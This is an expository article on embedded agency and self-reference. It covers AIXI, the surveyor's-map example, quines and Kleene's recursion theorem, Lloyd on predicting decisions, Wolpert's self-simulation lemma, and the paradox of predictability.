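# Circular self-reference in agents that model worlds containing themselves

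## Agents that are part of the world they model

An embedded agent is an agent that is a physical part of the world it models and acts on. People are embedded agents, as is any robot or program running on hardware inside the world it has to predict. An embedded agent faces a circular problem because what is true of the world depends partly on the agent's actions, which depend on its beliefs about the world. Most mathematical theories of rational choice avoid this problem by treating the agent as if it stood outside its environment. Agent foundations, a field between computer science, logic and decision theory, studies what happens without that assumption. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit research group, surveys the obstacles.

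### Models and evidence

An agent is anything that receives observations and chooses actions. Its environment is whatever produces the observations and responds to the actions. To choose well, the agent needs a world-model, which is whatever it uses to represent and predict its world. In the Bayesian approach the world-model is a collection of hypotheses, each one a candidate account of how the environment works, with a probability attached to each. The probabilities the agent starts with are its prior. Bayes' rule then fixes how they change when evidence $e$ comes in:

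$$P(h\mid e)=\frac{P(e\mid h)\,P(h)}{P(e)}$$

The new probability of hypothesis $h$ is its old probability multiplied by the probability of the evidence given $h$, divided by the overall probability of the evidence.

A delivery robot in front of an unfamiliar door has two hypotheses: the door is sound and opens on 90% of attempts, or it is faulty and opens on 30%. The robot's prior probability for each is 50%. It pushes, and the door opens. "Sound" now has weight 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and "faulty" has 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. Dividing each by their total of 0.60 gives probabilities of 75% and 25%. On the next attempt the door sticks. The weights become 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.075 and 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.175, so the probability that the door is sound falls to 30%.

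The calculation is easy because the example makes three simplifying assumptions. The first is that each hypothesis gives an exact probability for each observation. The second is that one of the two hypotheses is true, which is called realizability or, in game theory, a grain of truth. If the door in fact opens only on Tuesdays, the robot can never come to believe this, however often it pushes, because that is not one of its hypotheses. The third is that neither hypothesis involves the robot itself.

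### What no program can work out

Some of the trouble with self-modelling comes from limits on computation, which Alan Turing set out in the 1930s. A Turing machine is an idealized computer with a finite number of internal states that reads and writes symbols, one square at a time, on an endless tape. A fixed table of rules determines what it writes, which way it moves and which state it enters next. Most computer scientists accept that Turing machines can compute anything that any step-by-step procedure can. The definition allows unlimited memory and time, so, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* points out, a proof that no Turing machine can compute something is very strong, because it applies to every computer that anyone could build.

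The halting problem is the best-known task of this kind. The task is to find a general method that determines, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. If such a method existed as a program called Checker, a programmer could use it to write a second program, Contrary. Contrary reads the text of any program and uses Checker to predict whether that program would stop when given its own text. It then runs forever if Checker answers "stops", and stops if Checker answers "runs forever". When Contrary is given its own text, whatever Checker answers about that run is wrong, so Checker cannot exist. The prediction fails because the program being predicted has access to the prediction and does the opposite. The same pattern also occurs outside mathematics.

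In *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1939), Turing imagined giving a machine access to "a kind of oracle", about which he specified only that it "cannot be a machine". An oracle is an imagined device that answers questions no ordinary program can answer; Demski and Garrabrant liken it to a book of answers. A machine with an oracle for the halting problem could look up whether any ordinary program stops. But Turing showed that the contradiction recurs for machines with oracles, so no such machine can determine, for every machine with the same oracle, whether it will print digits forever. A stronger oracle could settle that question, but not the corresponding question about machines that use the stronger oracle. Adding stronger oracles therefore produces a hierarchy of increasingly powerful machines, none of which can answer this question for every machine at its own level.

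### AIXI, an agent outside its world

The standard theory of an ideal dualistic agent, one that stands outside its environment and meets it only through fixed inputs and outputs, is AIXI. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes it in one line, which in a slightly shorter notation comes to this:

$$\text{action in cycle }k=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{x_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{x_m}\Big[\sum_{t=k}^{m}r_t\Big]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\mathbf{a})=\mathbf{x}}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

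The agent and the environment take turns for $m$ cycles. In cycle $k$, the agent takes action $a_k$, and the environment returns $x_k$, which consists of an observation, such as a camera image, and a numerical reward $r_k$. The bold letters $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{x}$ stand for the sequences over all $m$ cycles. The formula is easiest to read from right to left.

Each $q$ is a hypothesis about the environment, written as a program that takes the agent's actions as input and outputs observations and rewards. $U$ is a universal Turing machine, which can run any program. The last sum includes only the programs whose output matches the history so far and the possible future under consideration. This is an all-or-nothing form of Bayesian updating, since a program that gets a single past observation wrong is permanently excluded. The term $2^{-\ell(q)}$ is the prior, where $\ell(q)$ is the program's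 length in bits. A 10-bit program gets a weight of 1/1024 and a 20-bit program gets about a millionth, so simple worlds get far more weight than complicated ones.

The expression in square brackets is the total reward from the current cycle through the last. To its left, the sums average over what the agent might observe, and the maximizations select the best action at each step. They alternate because the agent will see the results of each action before choosing the next. The "arg max" at the front gives the action to take now. Suppose one cycle remains and only two programs fit the history: a 10-bit program in which going left earns a reward of 1 and going right earns nothing, and a 12-bit program in which the rewards are reversed. The shorter program has four times the weight of the longer one, so the expected reward is 0.8 for going left and 0.2 for going right, and AIXI goes left.

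AIXI is still used as a benchmark. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) measures intelligence as expected reward over all computable environments, with more weight on the simpler ones, which makes AIXI the upper bound. But nobody can run AIXI, because evaluating the last sum exactly requires knowing which programs will ever produce the required output, and some will run forever without producing it. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter calls this incomputability the model's major drawback.

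None of AIXI's hypotheses can exactly describe a world that contains AIXI, because every hypothesis is a computable program and AIXI itself is not computable. Demski and Garrabrant call such an agent "dualistic" and describe it as "made out of a different sort of stuff" from its environment.

Other writers make the same distinction in different terms. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call AIXI a "Cartesian dualist" because nothing that happens in the environment can overwrite its policy. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, use "decoupled" instead, and reserve "universe" for the agent and its environment together. Hutter's 2012 article describes AIXI as "embedded" in an unknown environment, but there the word means only that the two interact. The article also leaves open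 whether AIXI is self-aware, in the technical sense of having and using a model of its own algorithm.

### Alexei and Emmy

Demski and Garrabrant use two characters to explain the contrast. One of them, Alexei, is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so for him it is a function that turns button presses into pixels. He can hold every game he might be playing in his head, and is uncertain only about which one it is. He never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game and nothing in it can change how he thinks. AIXI is a formal theory of agents like Alexei.

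Emmy is part of the world she is trying to improve, with no screen or controller separating her from the rest of it. Because she is smaller than the world, she cannot store one exact model of it, let alone many to choose among. She is made of the same material as everything around her, so she can study, improve or damage herself. The world may also contain copies of her, or other agents that are predicting her. It is even hard to say what it means for her to choose an action, since the action she will take is itself a fact about the world.

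Demski and Garrabrant object to AIXI because Emmy faces problems of a different kind from Alexei's, so a good approximation to his solution may not solve hers. They accept that every idealization leaves things out, which is a natural defence of AIXI, and they do not object to a theory merely because nobody can run it. Whether their objection holds depends on which of Emmy's several problems one considers.

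### The loop and five difficulties

Alexei's button presses change what is on the screen, but the rules of the game stay the same whatever he believes about them. Emmy has no such fixed target. Write $M$ for her world-model, $a(M)$ for the action she takes when she holds that model, and $W(a)$ for the world that results from action $a$. Her model is accurate only if

$$M \text{ describes } W(a(M)).$$

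Emmy's model of the world affects how she acts, and her actions change the world that the model must describe. She cannot find out what the world is like before deciding what to do, because her decision is part of that world.

Often the loop does no harm, as when someone who expects to be at the station at nine sets off in time to be there. Demski and Garrabrant give a case where it does cause harm. A surveyor, say, wants an accurate map of the final route of a road that is still under construction, but the builders will see her map and build the road to contradict it. If the road can pass a hill to the east or the west, they will choose whichever side the map doesn't show. MIRI's *Embedded World-Models*, a web version of their survey, explains that "different maps create different worlds".

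The surveyor's prediction is self-defeating. Any definite map she drew would be wrong, so more memory or a faster computer would not help her. She is in the same position as Checker, and the builders are in the same position as Contrary.

If the mapmaker's crew instead trusts the map and builds whatever it shows, she has the opposite problem. A map with the road to the east will be correct, and so will a map with the road to the west. Accuracy gives no reason to prefer either, so in effect she decides where the road goes. Demski and Garrabrant note that a powerful predictor can steer an agent that tends to act as the predictor tells it that it will, by choosing which of the self-fulfilling predictions to announce.

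A separate problem from these two is that a model may be too big to fit inside the agent. A map correct in every detail would have to show the surveyor's office, the map on her desk and the contents of her head. Likewise, a self-model that copied the agent piece by piece would be as big as the whole agent. But an agent might still be able to hold a complete description of itself, because a description can be much shorter than the thing it describes.

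Lack of computation is a separate problem from lack of room, though the two are easy to confuse. Emmy might know the true laws of physics and the exact starting state of her universe, both compact enough to write down, and still be able to work out only a few of the consequences. She could also have the full text of her own program and not know what it will lead her to do, if the only sure way to find out is to run it, which she is already doing. Two agents who each try to predict the other by running the other's program in full will never finish. Uncertainty about what follows from one's existing beliefs is called logical uncertainty. Bayes' rule does not account for it. The robot at the door could update only because it knew exactly what each hypothesis predicted.

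The remaining difficulty is that an agent that knows what it will do can't use the usual Bayesian method to evaluate the alternatives. Suppose Emmy has worked out that she will turn left. To judge whether left is the better choice, she has to consider what would happen if she turned right. The usual method divides the probability that she turns right and a given outcome follows by the probability that she turns right. Both are zero, so the result is undefined.

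These problems need to be distinguished because a remedy for one may not help with another, or may make it worse. Unlimited computing power would let Emmy work out her own behaviour, but this would give her the zero-over-zero problem. Demski and Garrabrant observe that a Bayesian agent that knows its own source code and all the consequences of its beliefs should know its own action. Keeping Emmy ignorant of herself does not reliably solve the problem, because someone else in her world may be able to predict her action and tell her. The contrary builders will prove any surveyor's map wrong, whatever her size, speed or degree of self-knowledge, as long as she has to show them one definite map.

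Opinions differ on what the circularity mainly threatens. The forum post *self reference breaks the orthogonality thesis* argues that it threatens the combination of high intelligence with certain goals, because a sufficiently powerful agent must value keeping its world-model intact or it will corrupt that model and break down. A commenter replied that the circularity does not seem to limit intelligence and is mostly a matter of avoiding "mindcrime", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for moral harm done inside an AI's computations, such as harm to conscious beings it simulates.

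## Whether a model can contain a complete description of itself

If the surveyor's map were correct in every detail, it would have to show itself lying on her desk. The map on the map would have to show a smaller one, and the series would never end. A familiar argument applies this reasoning to embedded agents:

1. A perfect model of the world represents everything in the world.
2. The agent is in the world and the model is in the agent, so a perfect model represents itself.
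3. To represent a thing perfectly, a model needs a separate part for every part of that thing.
4. The model therefore contains a model of itself, which contains a model of that model, without end.
5. An agent is finite and has no room for an endless series of parts, so it can't have a perfect model.

A complete description doesn't need a separate part for every part of the thing it describes, although a map drawn to scale does. The argument that a model cannot contain a complete description of itself is weak because it assumes that all models work like such maps. For example, "Write a 7, then keep writing 7s forever" completely describes an endless string of digits. Similarly, a floor plan can show the last room's exit leading back to the first room, so the plan is finite even though a visitor could walk through doors forever.

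The argument is also vague about what a perfect self-model would include. The model could include the agent's exact source code, which the agent can store in full; a full record of its current memory, which it can store only if the contents are repetitive enough to compress; or an account of everything it will do, which it has no general way to work out in advance.

### A program that contains its own text

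A quine is a program that produces its own source code without reading it from outside. One can write a quine in English:

> Print the following words twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following words twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows this instruction writes out the whole line again, exactly. The line has two parts, an instruction and a quotation of that instruction. The quotation doesn't need to contain a further quotation, because the reader uses the same words twice, once as plain text and once inside quotation marks. That is how a quine avoids the regress. In the programming language Python, the same trick takes two lines:

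```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores a template in which `%r` marks a slot, `\n` a line break and `%%` a single percent sign. The second line fills the slot with a quoted copy of the template and prints the result, which matches the program character for character.

Printing is only one of the things a program can do with its own text. A small change gives a program that measures itself:

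```
s = 's = %r\nt = s %% s\nprint(len(t))'
t = s % s
print(len(t))
```

The program prints 63, the number of characters in its own text, including the two line breaks. With a different ending, it could search that text for errors or pass it to a simulator.

The logician Stephen Kleene proved the general result, known as his second recursion theorem. Give every program a number, and write $\varphi_e(y)$ for the output of program number $e$ on input $y$. Then for every computable function $f$ of two inputs there is a program $e$ such that, for all $y$,

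$$\varphi_e(y)=f(e,y).$$

For anything a computer can do with a program's text and some further input, there is a program that does it with its own text and that input.

The proof needs one editing operation. Given a program $x$ that takes two inputs, a computer can build a new program that has a value $z$ written into it as the first input and waits only for the second. Call the new program's number $s(x,z)$, so that $\varphi_{s(x,z)}(y)=\varphi_x(z,y)$. Now take the function that turns $x$ and $y$ into $f(s(x,x),y)$. Since $f$ and $s$ are both computable, some program $n$ computes this function:

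$$\varphi_n(x,y)=f(s(x,x),y).$$

Let $e=s(n,n)$, which is program $n$ with its own number written into it. Then

$$\varphi_e(y)=\varphi_{s(n,n)}(y)=\varphi_n(n,y)=f(s(n,n),y)=f(e,y).$$

The number $n$ corresponds to the template in the Python program, and $s(n,n)$ to the template with a copy of itself in the slot.

People once used a similar regress to argue that no physical system could copy itself without destroying itself. In *Implications of computer science theory for the simulation hypothesis*, Wolpert (2024) recalls that John von Neumann refuted this by designing a self-copying pattern for a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change by fixed rules. Von Neumann's proof was essentially the same as Kleene's.

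Kleene's theorem shows that a program can use its own complete source code, but it does not guarantee that the program will finish or determine what that code does. Let $f(e,y)$ be "run program $e$ on $y$ and add one to the answer". By the theorem, some program computes one more than its own output. This is not a contradiction, because the program runs forever and has no output.

### A record of the agent's whole memory

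Source code leaves out much of what explains a program's behavior. For example, the code that defines a neural network's artificial neurons and learning rule does little to explain why the network misclassified a picture. The explanation depends on the connection strengths that training produced, which are stored in memory. If those strengths never change again, a programmer can write them into the source code, and a quine will reproduce them too. Memory that changes as the agent works, including the part that holds its self-model, is harder to include.

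Take an agent with 8 bits of memory, 4 of which it reserves for a record of all 8. The memory can be in 256 states. The record has only 16 possible values, and under any fixed rule for reading it, each value describes at most one full state. So at most 16 of the 256 states contain a correct description of themselves. In general, if the memory has $N$ bits and the record takes up $m$ of them, the fraction of states that correctly describe themselves is at most

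$$\frac{2^m}{2^N}=2^{-(N-m)}.$$

With just 20 bits outside the record, that is less than one state in a million.

The rule for reading the record determines which states are the exceptions. Suppose the rule is "the other half of memory is a copy of this half". Then the 16 self-describing states are the ones whose two halves match. There is no regress in these states, because the record doesn't need a smaller record inside it. But this kind of complete self-description requires the agent to store everything twice, which halves the amount of distinct information it can hold. An agent that fills its memory with unpredictable sensor data can't describe itself this way.

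Most agents would have little reason to build a complete self-model. A self-model can include the agent's full source code and only a summary of the rest. An agent may also be able to look up any piece of its memory when it needs to, even though it can't represent all the pieces at once. Or it can save a snapshot of itself and study that slightly earlier version.

An agent could even build an exact replica of itself and inspect it. Because the replica is outside the agent, the agent needs no model inside a model and can look up details in the replica as needed. But the size limit applies again if the agent tries to take in the whole replica at once. A complete world-model would also have to cover the replica, since it is one more object in the world.

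### An exact world with a stand-in for the agent

The regress argument assumes that an agent's model of a world containing the agent must include the agent's own source code. Commenters in forum debates about embedded agency have pointed out that the model can instead include a program with quite different code that behaves identically.

Suppose an agent with program $A$ operates a lamp's switch. Let $A'$ be a very short program that presses the switch if the lamp is off and otherwise does nothing, and let $W(A')$ be an exact description of the world in which $A'$ operates the switch. Program $A$ is much longer. It stores the full text of $W(A')$, uses it to calculate what happens to the lamp if someone presses the switch and if nobody does, and then does whatever leaves the lamp on. $A$ and $A'$ do the same thing in every situation, so $W(A')$ predicts the lamp perfectly even when $A$ operates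 the switch.

The text of $A$ contains the text of $W(A')$, which contains the text of $A'$, and the series stops there. $A'$ could not have stored $W(A')$, because $W(A')$ contains all of $A'$ and is longer than it, but $A$ can. In this case the agent's program is longer than an exact description of the world the agent lives in. This is possible because any program has infinitely many equivalents, some far longer than others. So the fact that the agent is part of the world doesn't show that its model must be too small.

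The self-reference in this example is implicit, since nothing in $W(A')$ is labelled "me". $A$ could make fuller use of the model if it discovered that $A'$ always acts as $A$ does. This may be hard because, by Rice's theorem, no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program computes the same function as a given one. Proving equivalence is easy for programs as simple as the two lamp programs, and an agent might find the proof.

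The argument establishes less if an "exact" model must match more than outward behaviour. $A$ takes longer to run than $A'$ and uses more electricity. If the world contains a meter that switches the lamp off when the agent draws too much power, $W(A')$ will predict the lamp's state incorrectly. An agent in that world needs a model that includes its own program rather than an equivalent one, and it can use Kleene's construction to build one.

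### Predicting a decision before making it

An agent with its own source code might try to find out what it will do by simulating that code step by step until it sees which action the program ends in, and then acting. Suppose it acts at step $t$. The simulated run also lasts $t$ steps, and simulating it takes at least $t$ steps, so the agent can't act before step $t+1$. This contradicts the assumption that it acts at step $t$, whatever $t$ is, so the agent simulates forever and never acts.

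Some agents can avoid circular self-reference with a shortcut that predicts a decision without simulating the steps before it. For example, if a program always reaches its last line, and that line is "turn left, whatever happened above", reading the line is enough to predict that the program will turn left. *A Turing test for free will* (Lloyd, 2013) argues that not every decision has such a shortcut.

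Lloyd models a decision-maker, or "decider", as a Turing machine that receives a description of a problem and answers yes or no, or else never answers. The proof about the halting problem shows that no method can predict every decider. But decisions in real life have deadlines. For example, a dog that has not decided to run away by a certain moment has to fight. Lloyd therefore adds a time limit of $T$ steps, where $T$ depends on the lengths of the decider's program and of the problem, and treats a failure to answer by then as a no. An observer can then, in principle, predict every decision by running the decider until the deadline.

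But no general method can always predict a decider's answer within the time limit. If one could, someone could use it to build a decider that gives the opposite of whatever the method predicts for it, like Contrary, the program in the halting-problem proof. Ignoring a small overhead, as Lloyd does in his sketch, this decider also finishes in time, so the method gets it wrong. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns devised this kind of argument in 1965, and Lloyd extends it to deciders that answer questions about themselves. He concludes that "it is less efficient to simulate yourself than it is simply to be yourself".

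That slogan is stronger than the theorem. Lloyd proves that any general method for predicting decisions must take longer than the decider on *some* of them. He then writes that, in general, no decider can know her decision without a process at least as involved as the one that produces it, which is easy to misread as a claim about every individual decision. His own anecdote contradicts that reading. For years he would study the menu at a restaurant in Santa Fe, feeling that anything was possible, and then order the same half plate of chile rellenos, as his wife always knew he would. He also accepts that a neuroscientist monitoring a person's brain might predict a decision before the person makes it.

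An embedded agent can therefore know a good deal about its future behaviour. For example, it may be certain that it will stop at the next red light. But it has no procedure that correctly predicts every decision and always finishes before the decision is made. Lloyd notes that successively better algorithms can lower the failure rate, but each must still fail some of the time.

Lloyd uses these results to explain why people feel free even if physics determines their actions. His "Turing test" consists of four questions a decider asks itself: whether it makes decisions, whether it makes them by reasoning that a computer could simulate, whether it can at least partly simulate itself and others, and whether it can predict its own decisions. A decider that answers yes to the first three and no to the last will probably believe it has free will. Lloyd says that a decider that answers yes to all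 four is lying. This is true if the last question covers all of its decisions, but most people can honestly say that they predict some of theirs.

### Simulating a universe from inside

A complete world-model has to cover the agent as well as its surroundings. Wolpert asks whether a computer could manage this for an entire universe. He studies the simulation hypothesis, the idea that our universe is a program running on someone's computer, and adds the possibility of self-simulation, in which a computer simulates the whole universe it is in, including itself. Wolpert first circulated the work in 2024 and revised that version in March 2026. He also presents it in a journal article, *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis* (2025).

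Wolpert divides a universe into a computer and everything else, which he calls its environment. Time passes in steps, and the laws are deterministic. The environment has a finite number of possible states, while the computer can add memory whenever it needs more. The function $g(t,w,n)$ gives the state of the whole universe after $t$ steps if the environment starts in state $w$ and the computer starts with program $n$.

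He then needs two assumptions. One is the physical Church-Turing thesis, which in his version means a Turing machine can compute $g$. The other is the reverse thesis, that the universe can run any Turing machine, given the right starting conditions. A universe could satisfy either without the other. If the laws of one universe are computable, and another universe can run any Turing machine, it follows almost immediately that a computer in the second can simulate the first.

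When the two universes are the same, the computer needs the exact starting state of its own universe to simulate it, and that state includes the program the computer starts with. So the program must contain a description of a state that contains the program. Wolpert writes this requirement as a fixed-point equation, whose solution is an input that a function returns unchanged, and observes that at first sight the equation might have no solution. If it had none, no universe could satisfy both assumptions.

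Kleene's theorem supplies a solution. Choose the moment $t$ to simulate. Since $g$ is computable, the theorem applies to the function that takes a program and an environment and returns the state of the universe at $t$. So there is a program $n^*$ such that, for every environment $w$,

$$\varphi_{n^*}(w)=g(t,w,n^*).$$

The left side is what $n^*$ outputs when it receives the state of the environment as data. The right side is the state at time $t$ of the universe in which the computer started with exactly that program. Wolpert assumes a slightly stronger form of the reverse thesis, in which the computer starts with only the program and reads in the state of the environment afterwards. Under that assumption, a computer loaded with $n^*$ will read its surroundings and eventually stop with its memory holding a complete description of the universe at time $t$, including what the computer contained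 at that time.

This is the self-simulation lemma. The same program works for every starting state of the environment, and an algorithm can construct it from $t$ and the laws of the universe. A different $t$ generally requires a different program.

Wolpert contrasts his result with a cruder kind of self-reference, in which a universal machine receives its own description as input along with some data. That machine computes what it would do with the data alone, but its actual input also includes the description. Adding another description to correct the mistake changes the input again, so a machine that must receive its self-description from outside would need an infinitely long input. The program $n^*$ avoids this regress because, like a quine, it reconstructs its own text.

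### Why the simulation always finishes late

The computer can never complete its description of time $t$ by time $t$. If it did, its memory at time $t$ would consist of the answer, because Wolpert's definition requires the computer to stop when it finishes and leave the answer in place. But the answer describes both the environment and the computer's memory at time $t$, encoded as a pair, so the memory would have to be longer than itself. This argument assumes that an encoded pair is always longer than either of its members, which is slightly stronger than the assumptions Wolpert states but true of ordinary encodings.

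He considers the reply that a short program could represent the endlessly nested description. He agrees that the program would fit in the memory, but answers that a computer trying to decode it would never finish.

The delay also explains how self-simulation is compatible with the limit on memory. The computer describes the state it had at time $t$ at a later time, using memory it has gained since. An agent whose memory cannot grow could store a full record of its earlier contents and its surroundings only if all of that were compressible.

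The running time always exceeds $t$, so it grows without limit as $t$ does, but Wolpert points out that a program for a later moment may finish sooner than a program for an earlier one. He leaves open how short the delay can be relative to $t$, and how hard it is to find $n^*$.

Since the answer comes after time $t$, a computer could satisfy the definition by staying blank until then and copying down what it observes. Wolpert calls this cheating and rules it out by cutting the computer off from its environment after an early step. Even then, the computer can save the starting data, do nothing but count until time $t$, and afterwards work out what the environment was doing. Its own state at time $t$ is trivial to describe because it was only counting.

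Wolpert's more satisfying example is a computer that runs continuously, computing the state of the universe at a series of moments, always a little behind. When it finishes one state, it starts computing the state of the universe at the moment it finished, which includes the computer with the previous result in its memory.

In this example, the regress is finite. Suppose the simulation runs ten times slower than the universe. After 1,000 steps, the computer has simulated the universe up to step 100. In that state, the simulated computer has reached step 10, and the computer inside that simulation has reached step 1. Each layer is behind the one that contains it, and time comes in whole steps, so only finitely many layers have started at any moment. The series of copies inside copies that Wolpert describes is infinite only if the universe and the computer both go on forever.

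A self-simulating computer can perfectly describe what it was doing at time $t$, but only when it is too late to affect what it does at time $t$. For an agent that has to choose, this delay matters more than the completeness of the description. Because of the delay, the lemma doesn't conflict with Lloyd's theorem, and the lemma doesn't help a forecaster whose announcement changes the outcome.

### What Wolpert does not claim

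Wolpert proves that self-simulation is logically possible. He does not assume that either thesis holds in our universe or investigate whether known physics allows a self-simulating computer. He notes that cosmology might prevent our universe from running every Turing machine, and he asks whether the quantum no-cloning theorem, by which no device can copy an arbitrary unknown quantum state, would rule out self-simulation at the quantum level. He usually uses "universe" to mean a simplified description of part of one. He sketches how the framework might apply to our universe, using an isolated region that obeys classical mechanics and contains a computer with extendable memory.

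One of the assumptions is stronger than necessary, because a universe that simulates itself up to time $t$ only has to be able to run the one program that does so. But Wolpert uses Rice's theorem to argue that, even for idealized universes, no algorithm can determine in every case whether a universe can simulate itself.

Vazza (2025), in *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, uses the link between information and energy to assess whether simulating our universe is physically realistic, and concludes that it is nearly impossible that we live in a simulation. In the blog post *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*, critics who published a reply to Vazza summarize his result as showing that a universe like ours cannot simulate a similar universe, and object that this misses the basic premise of Bostrom's version of the hypothesis. If Vazza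 is right, self-simulation in full detail is not feasible in our universe, but the lemma would still hold for any universe that meets its conditions.

### Identical copies

If people in a self-simulating universe run the computer, the simulation contains people who also run a computer, think the same thoughts and do the same things. Wolpert distinguishes this from cloning, where the copy starts to diverge from the original as soon as it exists. In a self-simulation, the copies do not diverge as long as the simulation is accurate, and the people outside control the machine on which their counterparts depend. He argues that people could not determine by observation which of the two they are, and that asking which is "really us" is meaningless. The abstract of the journal version calls the instances "both equally 'real'".

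Kleene's theorem gives only a computer whose output exactly matches a state of the universe. It is a further claim about minds that a person whose life is computed is a person at all, or is the same person as the one outside. Whether such copies would matter morally depends on that claim. Wolpert says that his framework does not distinguish real universes from ones that are "only simulations", because he adopts the viewpoint of the simulation hypothesis. His conclusion about identity therefore rests on that choice as well as on the lemma. He also grants that the nested instances evolve at different speeds, though the people inside would not notice.

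Wolpert thinks that self-simulation may invalidate attempts to estimate the probability that we are in a simulation. Such estimates compare the number of simulated people with the number of unsimulated people, but in a self-simulation each person would be both, in a series of copies that nobody knows how to count. The delay between layers means there is a definite number of copies at any moment, but it doesn't settle whether to count them as many people or as one.

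## Predictions that change what they predict

An astronomer who predicts where Jupiter will be next year can ignore the effect of making the prediction. Rummens and Cuypers (2009) point out in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability* that the calculation, as a physical process, has some gravitational effect on the planet, but far too little to matter. But a forecast that a bank will fail can affect whether it does, because depositors who hear it may take their money out.

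Write $p$ for a prediction and $f(p)$ for what happens once the prediction has reached the people or machines it is about. The prediction is correct only if

$$f(p)=p.$$

A value that satisfies this equation is a fixed point of $f$. For Jupiter, $f$ is practically constant, so the only correct prediction is what the planet was going to do anyway. For the bank, $f$ depends on the depositors, and there may be zero, one, or several correct predictions.

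If the prediction has to be 0 or 1, $f$ can be only one of four functions. A subject that ignores predictions always does 0 or always does 1, so exactly one prediction is correct. A subject that does whatever it hears makes both predictions correct, and a subject that does the opposite makes both wrong. Three of the four functions therefore have a fixed point, which doesn't support Rummens and Cuypers' claim that equations of this kind generally have no solution, with the obedient subject as an exception. The share of functions with a fixed point falls as the number of possible predictions grows, but never below about 63%. Real reactions need not be spread evenly over the possible functions, however, and a single contrary subject is enough to defeat a forecaster.

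### A program that does the opposite

The trick behind Contrary, the program in the halting-problem proof, works against any program that predicts what programs will do. Suppose a program called Forecast predicts whether a program will output 0 or 1. A contrary program can run Forecast on its own text and output the digit that Forecast didn't predict, so Forecast either gets that program wrong or never answers.

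Logicians call this a diagonal argument, after a table with a row for every program and a column for every program's text. Each cell holds the output of one program on one text. Flipping each entry on the diagonal, where each program runs on its own text, gives a sequence that matches no row.

When the builders contradict the surveyor's map, $f$ swaps east and west, so it has no fixed point. The builders have an easier job than the contrary program because they only have to look at the map, while the program has to contain Forecast and wait for it to finish.

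### The paradox of predictability

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew the laws of physics and the position and motion of every particle, and could therefore predict everything. In *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, Ismael asks what would happen if such an intelligence had to reveal its prediction to a counterpredictive device, a machine designed to act against any prediction it receives. Philosophers call this the paradox of predictability. The device doesn't need free will, since it can be a computer that prints 1 when it reads 0 and 0 when it reads 1.

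Rummens and Cuypers give the example of a referendum. A predictor writes a prediction $P$, either 0 or 1, on a slip of paper. A voter reads the slip and then casts the opposite vote, $A=\text{not-}P$. The prediction is correct only if $P=A$, so the predictor has to solve $P=\text{not-}P$, which is impossible.

More knowledge does not help the predictor. Suppose it always writes 0 when it can't find a solution. Then it can work out that it will write 0 and that the voter will choose 1. It knows the right answer but cannot write it down, because if it wrote 1 the voter would choose 0. An observer outside the universe, whose predictions never reach anyone inside, would not have this problem. Rummens and Cuypers conclude that determinism guarantees that everything is predictable from outside the universe, but not from inside.

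Rummens and Cuypers also explain why earlier attempts to reach this conclusion failed. Karl Popper argued in 1950 that a physical predictor cannot fully describe its own describing, or hold enough information about itself. These are limits on the predictor's capacity, but a contrary subject defeats even a predictor without them. Popper also used Gödel's incompleteness theorem, by which a consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. He suggested that a computer could not predict whether it would later be able to answer a question of this sort about itself. Rummens and Cuypers reply that a better computer could return an error message whenever anyone asked it a mathematical question, which would be easy to predict.

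Donald MacKay argued from 1960 onwards that a person's brain state stays "logically indeterminate" until the moment of free choice. He counted a prediction as true only if it would hold whether or not the person learned of it and believed it. Rummens and Cuypers find this implausible, because it means that the truth of a statement about what someone will do cannot depend on earlier events that help cause the action. A fixed-point prediction only needs to be right when the person hears it, which is a weaker condition than MacKay's.

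### Secret predictions and the time to copy them

The voter can defy the prediction because she has seen it. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, tried to drop this condition. He noticed that people often discover predictions nobody has announced. For example, an insurer who turns down a driver with a terrible record shows that he expects another accident, and the driver may prove him wrong by taking more care.

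Scriven calls a person contrapredictive if they value surprising the predictor more than any difference between their options. Suppose someone values two options at 3 and 5, and a surprise at 4. If the predictor expects them to take the better option, taking the worse one gives them 3 + 4 = 7 rather than 5, so they will always defy the prediction. Suppose they also have all the predictor's information and enough time to work out what follows from it. If the information implied a correct prediction, they would derive the same prediction and do something else. Scriven concludes that the predictor cannot derive a correct prediction from this information, even one kept secret.

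The philosopher David Lewis and Jane Richardson replied in 1966. Lewis and Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, show that the argument relies on a hidden assumption, which they call the Compatibility Premise. It holds that the predictor and the person avoiding prediction can both have enough time to finish their calculations. But the amount of calculation each one needs depends on how much the other does. Suppose each can find out what the other will do only by running through the other's whole calculation and then taking one more step. If the predictor takes $m$ steps and the avoider takes $n$, then both can finish only if

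$$m\ge n+1\quad\text{and}\quad n\ge m+1,$$

which is impossible. If only the predictor finishes, the prediction is correct. If only the avoider finishes, the predictor has no prediction to defy and can only guess.

Scriven has shown that for every predictor there could be an avoider who defeats it, but it doesn't follow that a single avoider could defeat every predictor, which is what he wanted to show. Giving the avoider unlimited time doesn't rescue the argument, since the predictor could have unlimited time too, and then perhaps neither would ever finish.

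This reply works against Scriven's version but not against the referendum. The voter reads the prediction on the slip, so she doesn't need to copy the predictor's calculation, however long it was. Rummens and Cuypers also set a definite time for the prediction, so the predictor can't wait until the voter has no time to react. The paradox therefore arises only if the predictor discloses the prediction in time or the subject can work it out in time.

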